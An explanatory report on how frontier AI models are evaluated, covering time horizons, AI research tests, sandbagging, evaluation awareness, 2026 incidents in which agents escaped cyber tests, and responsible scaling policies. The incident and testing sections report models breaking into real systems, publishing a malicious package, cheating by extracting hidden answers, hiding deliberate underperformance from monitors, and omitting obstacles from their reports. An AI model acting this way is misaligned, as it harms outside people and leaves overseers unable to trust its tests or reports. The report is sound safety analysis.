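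Realistic cyber tests have become dangerous to run. During what AISI described as a routine evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. AISI later investigated an attempt by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people install. AISI has since tightened the security of its tests. It also built a simulation to look for this behavior and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted such attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Cutting a model off from the internet makes a test safer but also less like a real attack.

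### Autonomy and the time horizon

Tests for loss of control measure what a model could do without human help. AISI's trends report described a set of tests for self-replication, in which a model has to obtain money and computing power, copy itself onto new machines and keep running there. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on the 11 tasks AISI reported, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. They were best at obtaining money and computing power and worse at copying themselves and continuing to run on the new machines. The tasks are simplified, and people would lose control of a model only if it completed all of them in a row, undetected.

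The time horizon is a more general measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in expert human working time, that an AI agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. It describes how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI runs. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete.

To measure it, METR pays skilled programmers and researchers to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that a few very slow people cannot distort much. Where METR has no reliable timings it uses estimates. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

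P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the formula gives exactly one half. Because of the logarithms, each doubling of the task's length changes the bracket by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from eight hours to sixteen.

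A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an illustrative b of 0.6 has a 1/(1 + exp(−1.2)), or about 77%, chance of completing a four-hour task, which is two doublings shorter than the horizon. For a 64-hour task, two doublings longer than the horizon, its chance is about 23%. It has an 80% chance on tasks of a little over three hours and a 99% chance on tasks of less than five minutes. A model with a long 50% horizon can therefore still fail quite often on short tasks. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones would spoil the result.

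A model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, even near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. It estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a wide interval, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to find the task lengths at which a model starts to fail. If the model succeeds at nearly every task, there are too few failures to locate that point, and a couple of long tasks can shift the estimate by days. Data on how long tasks take humans were also weakest for the longest tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged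 its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more. The same problem had appeared earlier with Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) put at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

Cheating by models also makes their capabilities harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still judged, based on other benchmarks and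 the general trend, that the model could not fully automate AI research.

By then the test contributed little to the judgement it was supposed to inform. To fix this, METR updated the chart in November with a new set of much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reported the latest estimate in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January Cotra had put only a one-in-five chance on this length passing about 40 hours by the end of 2026.

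The growth rate of time horizons has held up better than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the timings could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questioned the assumption that every doubling is equally hard. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, it found that tasks that take a person between two and 30 minutes are nearly all of similar difficulty for an AI. Some of the early progress on the chart was therefore easier than it looked. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

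The larger dispute is about what the tasks leave out. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have a clear test of success, and METR compares its human timings to those of a new hire, not someone who already knows the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the horizons with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact multiples deserve little weight because Naam used extrapolations from a general capability index, not METR's direct measurements. But the gaps are much too large for extrapolation alone to explain, and a "one-week" horizon on the chart does not mean that a model can do a week of an employee's ordinary work.

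METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described agents that completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check, but were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Stealth and anticipating an adversary are among the abilities a model would most need to escape human control, so a long time horizon on software tasks overstates that danger for now.

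### Can a model do AI research?

Evaluators test separately for the ability to do AI research because a model that speeds up this research could shorten the time available to deal with every other risk. The work involves writing and running code, but also deciding which experiments are worth running and what to conclude from them, a skill researchers call taste.

Jaffe and Sherburn, of P-Zero Research, designed TasteVal to measure that skill separately from coding. The model under test proposes experiments in words, and a second AI, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single high-end chip and reports the results. The model keeps choosing what to try next until it has used 40 hours of computing time or 120 hours have passed. The eight tasks include choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts. For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with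 relevant research experience. At least two of them attempted each task with the same coding assistant, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept the best attempt.

Their main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best human needed 40 hours of computing time to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it would typically match an expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The best models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

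The same runs can also support a less alarming interpretation. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the quality of each model's final result, regardless of how long it took, and found that it has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. The two rates are compatible because improvements come slowly late in a run, so a model slightly better than the expert can reach the expert's final score many hours sooner. Those hours would matter to a company short of computing power, while someone worried about AI making discoveries that people can't would look at the quality of the results.

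The evidence on that question is mixed. An AI reviewer sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found no component that wasn't already in the literature. The human experts invented nothing either, so the tasks may not require invention. Models were worse than the best humans at telling a real improvement from luck. In the strongest human runs, the experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical experiments, whereas Claude Fable 5.1, one of the best models, rarely repeated an experiment.

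TasteVal also gives the model a problem and a fast, accurate score, and in real research, researchers often have neither. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The TasteVal result is good evidence that models can now beat capable researchers at improving a number on a well-defined, small-scale problem, but much weaker evidence about how well they choose the problem.

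Benchmarks can't directly measure whether a company has crossed its threshold for AI research. Anthropic's threshold is met when AI capabilities are advancing, or about to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Checking this requires a company's internal records. METR spent months examining Anthropic's, and Cotra concluded from the public version of METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence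 was open to more than one interpretation even for the people who saw it.

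## Why a reassuring test result can be wrong

A model that completes a dangerous task even once has shown that it can do it, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't. The model may lack the ability or may not have been trying, or the testers may have prompted it badly, chosen the wrong task or stopped too soon. The same is true of tests of what a model is inclined to do, where one attempt to break out of a test environment is stronger evidence than a hundred runs without an attempt.

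### What a clean record can show

In the most favorable case, the test is a perfect copy of real use and only luck can mislead. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p on each occasion, independently of the others. The chance of n clean trials in a row is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, statisticians usually set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

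(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 100 clean trials, the 95% upper bound is just under 3%, and a model with that rate would misbehave about 300 times in 10,000 uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates how a test with too few runs can miss rare misbehavior. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task and checked whether it falsified data labels. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs, while Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. A hundred runs were plenty to detect the behavior in Sol, but if Apollo had stopped at 100 for Astra, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

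The trials also have to be independent. A hundred runs of one scenario with the names changed are good evidence of how the model behaves in that scenario, but not in the others it will encounter.

The larger assumption behind a reassuring test result is that the model will behave in use as it did in the test. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would attack something it had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement. AISI then put Astra in a different simulation, in which the model had already failed at a hard cybersecurity task and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra went beyond what it was allowed to do in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI's instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, the figure fell to 2 in 500.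 OpenAI's 0% may have been accurate for its own scenario, but repeating that scenario would not have revealed how Astra behaved in AISI's.

The gap between how a model tests and how it behaves in use is probably widest when testers only ask it what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, imagine asking a model whether it would secretly copy itself to avoid being retired. The question points out the opportunity and offers two answers. A working agent would learn of its retirement from one email among others about lunch plans and a fire-safety policy, would have to notice that it could copy itself, and could do almost anything a remote worker can. They concede that the evidence is preliminary, but AISI's results suggest that even tests of a model's actions carry over poorly from one situation to another.

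### Weak tests and outgrown tests

Poor elicitation is the most familiar cause of false reassurance, and the easiest to fix. When Anthropic revised its RSP in October 2024, it admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk, and the models of that time were weak by today's standards. But poor elicitation can lead testers to greatly underestimate what a model can do. If a model solves a task on 20% of attempts, an attacker who tries ten times and can recognize a correct answer has an 89% chance of getting one. A tester who allows only one attempt will therefore badly underestimate the danger.

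The remedy is to keep improving prompts, tools and training until further effort stops raising the score. This takes time that outside testers rarely have. Apollo had three days with Astra, and only two of those days allowed high-volume testing with the model's reasoning visible.

Testers may also examine a different version of the model from the one that is released. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that AISI's experts took six hours to break OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the safeguards. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's statement that the fix works.

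A test also can't detect further improvement once a model gets the maximum score. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The next model can't score higher, even if it is much more dangerous. METR had to replace its time-horizon tasks for the same reason.

Safeguard tests that a model has outgrown are more misleading, because a perfect score looks like good news. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts using attacker models told to break earlier GPT models. A new model may resist those prompts because they were designed for other models, or because it trained on similar ones. OpenAI therefore generated half the prompts with an attacker it had kept out of training, and separately used attackers that adapt during a conversation. Astra improved against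 the adaptive attackers too, which is better evidence than a high score on the fixed set. For cyber skills, OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench from flaws from the previous three months, which the model is less likely to have seen in training. Such tests soon become outdated, so evaluators have to keep making new ones.

### The zone of ambiguity

Better tests don't always settle how risky a model is. When Anthropic (2026) revised its RSP again in February, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results.

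A developer in this position can still add safeguards as a precaution, as Anthropic did in May 2025. This works for a company willing to accept the burden, but it does much less to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give it evidence to take to governments and rivals, but it found that its own uncertainty made a weak case for industry-wide action. A rival that doesn't want to add safeguards can reasonably say that the same results don't demonstrate any danger.

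Faster uplift studies would narrow the zone. So would agreement, before the results come in, on who has to prove what.

### Sandbagging

Everything so far assumes that the model is performing as well as it can. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews OpenAI's system card for its November models and notes that scores on one group of biology tests fell slightly. This might be chance or a side effect of training for other things, but Mowshowitz also worried that the models might be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

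When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform, the model could do so without being caught by monitors built to detect it. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI's concession that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". This shows that Astra can hold back when told to, but it is much less clear whether it ever does so unprompted. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, has publicly described being "very worried" that it does so on safety-related tasks it dislikes, but this is one researcher's suspicion.

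A model's ability to hide deliberate failure matters even if it has no inclination to do so. When models were bad at hiding it, a low score and a clean report from the monitor suggested a real lack of skill. Now the clean report adds little, because a monitor that records only a model's actions can't easily distinguish a deliberate mistake from an accidental one. Developers have relied on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, to tell them apart, but OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought reveals less than its predecessor's did.

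The most useful remedies don't depend on the model's cooperation. Testers can train the model on similar tasks with correct answers and see whether its score jumps, which would suggest that it already had the skill. They can also compare abilities that normally improve together. If a model gets better at every part of biology except the questions that would trigger new safeguards, its developer should be suspicious. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its words. None of these methods is conclusive, and the first requires testers who know the correct answers, who will be harder to find as models overtake the experts. Until better methods exist, a low score on one dangerous task shouldn't outweigh high scores on related tasks.

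### Evaluation awareness

A model that can recognize a test could behave well only during tests. In October 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when it was being tested and told its testers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening."

Testers now measure how often models express awareness of being tested. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra did so in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At Astra's maximum effort, the rate was 50.6%. Given these rates and its short access to the model, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

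In the worst case, a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test. Only the trials it fails to recognize are then informative, so if it recognizes a share a of the n trials, the sampling bound rises from 3/n to roughly 3/(n(1 − a)). With half the trials recognized, 100 clean runs count as only 50, and the bound doubles to about 6%. With 90% recognized, only ten runs count, and the model could misbehave about a quarter of the time in real use. If it recognizes every trial, a clean record sets no limit on how often it could misbehave. Testers don't know a. They estimate it from what the model writes, and OpenAI warns that a model's reasoning about whether it is being tested may not stay visible there.

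The worst case may be too pessimistic. A model can notice a test and act as it would have anyway. It can even act worse if it decides that the scenario isn't real and nobody can get hurt. AISI couldn't rule this out for Astra, which often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes spotted flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks outsiders only when it correctly judges that they don't exist, AISI's 12% is less alarming than it looks.

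The best remedy so far is to build tests from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its own staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had the new model continue from there while another AI imitated the tools. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, such as disabling a monitoring system, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 9.6% of runs, more than Sol's 2.8% but far less than in Apollo's scenarios. Even on tasks where neither model voiced suspicion, Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

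This is some of the strongest published evidence that a newer model actually behaves better. But it covers only coding inside one company, and only suspicions that the models wrote down. The imitation was also good but imperfect. When a judge had to pick the real run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but showed more signs of evaluation awareness and was better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. Its similar scores are therefore weaker evidence of good behavior than the previous model's were. The new model was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, which makes its own account of a test less reliable.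 Mowshowitz expects that future versions will always be aware of tests unless OpenAI changes course. Two models are weak evidence for "always", though the trend between them is clear.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, called AI behavior that undermines control "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". One of its priorities is to develop evaluations that still work when the model has information about them.

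### When the tests themselves did harm

In July 2026, several OpenAI models escaped from an isolated cybersecurity test by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, then entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

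In response, OpenAI tightened isolation and began monitoring all Astra runs that use tools, with staff who can stop them. It also paused some of its work and required new models to pass alignment tests before employees could use them widely. California has sued the company over the attack. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a process for disclosing such behavior and came with six reports.

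The disclosure also prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in its own records. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. It found a fourth in August, in transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

One outside partner had built all four tests. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but the partner had mistakenly left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copying user data in bulk and deleting records. An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped when it realized they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other systems after it couldn't abort its task. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published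 a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.

Anthropic's first explanation, based on the models' written reasoning, was that they had mistaken the internet for part of the simulation. By September, Anthropic no longer accepted this. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model more often acknowledged possible harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to judge it to be real.

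Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had recklessly pursued the task despite possible harm. It found no sign of concealment, coordination or goals beyond the task. It also conceded that Claude's statements did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. The research model's decision to stop was partly luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

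The investigators didn't find a single root cause. One possible cause is training on badly built tasks that a model can pass only, or most easily, by cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that researchers deliberately trained on 80 such tasks. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems and behaved worse than Anthropic's released models. The experiment makes this explanation plausible but doesn't show that it accounts for the real incidents.

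Another incident with Mythos 5 happened in an AISI test that deliberately allowed internet access. The model overstepped the test's limits in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one of those runs, the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code.

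Anthropic's checks before release had found no sign of misbehavior this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. A handful of trials would have been enough to detect a rate that high, so the earlier tests missed it because they left out this situation, and running more of them would not have helped.

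Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved harmfully in about 30% of runs, but only after stating, correctly, that the scenario was simulated. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

These incidents only partly show that testing works as a warning. The evidence was in the test records, but nobody was looking for it. The Opus 4.6 case dated from January and went unnoticed until August, and the search began only after another company's accident. The warning eventually came from a close reading of transcripts, which isn't required to produce a test score. Developers who keep complete records and search them promptly would get much more from the tests they already run.

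The testing itself also created risk. The testers had switched off safeguards that released models carry, set tasks that reward persistence, and repeated them thousands of times. Anthropic thinks the behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, and calculates that the safeguards on its public Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked the three cases it studied in depth. Anthropic's own four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. The Hugging Face attack is harder to attribute to carelessness, because those agents escaped an environment that was supposed to be sealed.

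The sensible response is to contain such tests better, because abandoning them would leave the behavior in place and make it harder to find. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to keep cybersecurity tests offline by default, check that each task has a solution, monitor runs as they happen, and state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet." The models in the four incidents had instead been told, falsely, that they had no access.

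These are good rules, but they also make a clean result more likely. In AISI's simulation, ruling out the internet stopped almost all of Astra's out-of-bounds runs. A tester who follows the new rules will see a similar near-zero rate, while customers will keep writing vague instructions. Testers therefore still need to run the vague version in a complete simulation, where nobody can get hurt, but models are learning to recognize this kind of test.

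## How responsible scaling policies tie capabilities to safeguards

AI companies write scaling policies so that they have decided beforehand what to do with an unclear test result.

The twelve policies that METR compared share most of their parts. Each starts with a list of harms, usually in two to four areas such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and sets one or more capability thresholds in each area. The company commits to a testing schedule, since a model can gain abilities during training, or from a better scaffold months after release. If a model crosses a threshold, the company must apply deployment safeguards, which limit misuse, and security safeguards, which protect the weights. A named person or committee decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The last part, without which the policy would mostly describe good intentions,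 covers what the company will do if the model is ready before the safeguards are.

### AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's first responsible scaling policy, from September 2023, borrowed its structure from biosafety levels, which require stricter containment for more dangerous microbes. AI Safety Level 1 (ASL-1) was for systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. Anthropic put the language models of the time at ASL-2, because any dangerous information they gave was unreliable or no better than a search engine's. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or had low-level autonomous capabilities. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined, but promised to write the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below.

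Each level had its own safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research institute GovAI, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

Anthropic's original rules required it to test a model whenever the model's effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Effective compute counts both the computing power used in training and improvements in how efficiently developers use it. The tests had to be strict enough that a model that barely passed would still need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Since the next test came after a fourfold increase, a model that passed could not become dangerous before then.

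Setting the buffer required a forecast that nobody could make. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer and that it had relied on rough predictions instead. It had also finished one round of testing three days late and replaced its placeholder autonomy tasks with others without updating the policy. The three-day delay hardly matters, but the testing schedule was safe only if the buffer actually existed.

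Version 2, from October 2024, dropped the buffer and lengthened the interval to six months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it also replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement that Anthropic make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. "ASL" came to mean a set of safeguards rather than a class of model. In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its promise to write the next level's tests early, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups.

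These changes made the policy harder for outsiders to check, because a sixfold buffer is easier to verify than a judgement about what is "far enough". But they also put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which could not treat the model as safe if the evidence was unclear.

### The decision on Claude Opus 4

That burden of proof was decisive for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic's uplift trial found a high ratio, about 2.5, but the trial measured written plans and did not show that the model had crossed the threshold.

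Anthropic had been able to rule out that any earlier model had reached the threshold, but it could not do so for Claude Opus 4. It therefore released Opus 4 on 22 May under ASL-3 safeguards, and concluded that the model did not need ASL-4. It kept the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

Anthropic's choice looks right, because an unnecessary filter uses some computing power and inconveniences some biologists, while a missing one could contribute to a catastrophe. The choice was also easier because Anthropic had published its plans for ASL-3 safeguards seven months earlier, and the safeguards were ready when it needed them. The case therefore shows that the policy could get safeguards built on time, but not that Anthropic would have held back a finished model if they had been late.

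On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect the weights against sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously excluded only insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the danger from novices comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. This is plausible as a claim about likelihood, but a single employee who posted the weights online would give everyone an unguarded model. Relaxing a requirement days before it takes effect also invites the suspicion that the company could not meet it, whatever the real reason.

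### What the safeguards do

The main addition in May 2025 was a set of classifiers. These separate AI models check each request, and the reply as the main model writes it, and block the exchange if it involves weapons. Slower checks back up the classifiers. In the design Anthropic published in 2024, a model that is cheap to run would scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Staff would retrain the classifiers whenever someone found a new jailbreak, and vetted users with a legitimate need could get adjusted filters.

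To protect the weights, Anthropic planned to require more than one person's approval for access, grant access only temporarily, and plant fake weights as bait for intruders. It also limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because weight files are very large, this limit would slow a theft and give staff a better chance of noticing it.

The classifiers have done well in tests, though Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. In early 2025 it tried 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts on one of its models. Without classifiers, 86% worked, compared with 4.4% with classifiers. The classifiers required about 24% more computing power and led to slightly more refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic then challenged the public to get answers to eight forbidden questions. Within about a week, four people had succeeded on all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

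AISI's results for the industry are similar. It has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, but finding them is getting harder. Between two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to break the biological safeguards rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break would stop most of the novices the ASL-3 threshold concerns, but not a group that can hire an expert or that finds a working jailbreak someone else has posted.

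Outsiders know much less about how well the weights are protected, since a company that published its weak points would be helping burglars.

### The policy in force

Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026, mainly because it no longer wanted to promise safeguards that would apply whatever its competitors did. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

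The new RSP is built around a table with three columns: capability thresholds, what Anthropic plans to do at each one, and what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry column unilaterally. Of the four thresholds, two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in positions where they could do lasting damage, and one concerns automated research. None concerns cyberattacks, even though Anthropic's models broke into real systems in 2026.

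The lower chemical and biological threshold is close to the one at issue for Opus 4. Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model passes it make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic itself plans to keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones, with classifiers at least as robust as the first set. It expects to meet the industry recommendation continuously but does not guarantee this, because attackers keep adapting.

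The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs. Testers compare the model's effect with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed date matters because if they compared each model with the one released a month before, every model would seem to add very little and none would ever cross the threshold.

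At this level, the two columns differ. The industry recommendation is for safeguards that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably beat. That would probably mean security at about the fourth of the five levels defined by the research organization RAND, which is supposed to withstand most operations by leading state hackers. Anthropic's own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise governments on the most worrying routes to such weapons. Anthropic says it expects to meet the recommendation for the lower threshold, but it does not say so here. Earlier versions of the policy would have required Anthropic to pause until it had adequate safeguards. Now it publishes the gap between its plan and the recommendation, which is more candid than concealing it but puts much less pressure on the company to close it.

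That pressure is supposed to come from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on. The goals are not binding, though Anthropic says it will try not to weaken one merely because it is falling short. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build a method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers that did at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders who earn rewards through its bug bounty program. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it could do this by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it finished the work in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. The goal was specific, difficult and possible to fail. But the result shows that Anthropic has become better at finding jailbreaks, and gives little indication of how many remain.

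Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, as it did in August with its *Risk Report* (2026). The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and decide whether it justifies going ahead with development or release. They then send the report and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and help choose its directors.

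The Trust must approve a report beforehand only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk, and the board must then approve it too. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. The board only has to consult the Trust on changes to the RSP itself. Under the RSP, then, the Trust usually cannot stop a release.

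Unless the Trust requests outside review, Anthropic must obtain it only when a report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the automated-research threshold, and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not judge the conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete copy, have 30 days to comment, and may publish their disagreements, including over whether the redactions were justified. About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

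It is unclear whether the first condition now holds. In a stock-market filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the research threshold, based on the models it expects to build. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, puts that model below the threshold, with some uncertainty. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about the company's direction and the other about a single model. But the review rule applies to models, so Anthropic could arguably meet the threshold without triggering the review.

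In the RSP, Anthropic now makes no general promise to pause when safeguards are not ready. It promises only to delay under certain conditions that depend on competitors, though it can still choose to pause at any time. On 30 November, it said it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safeguards could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

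### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

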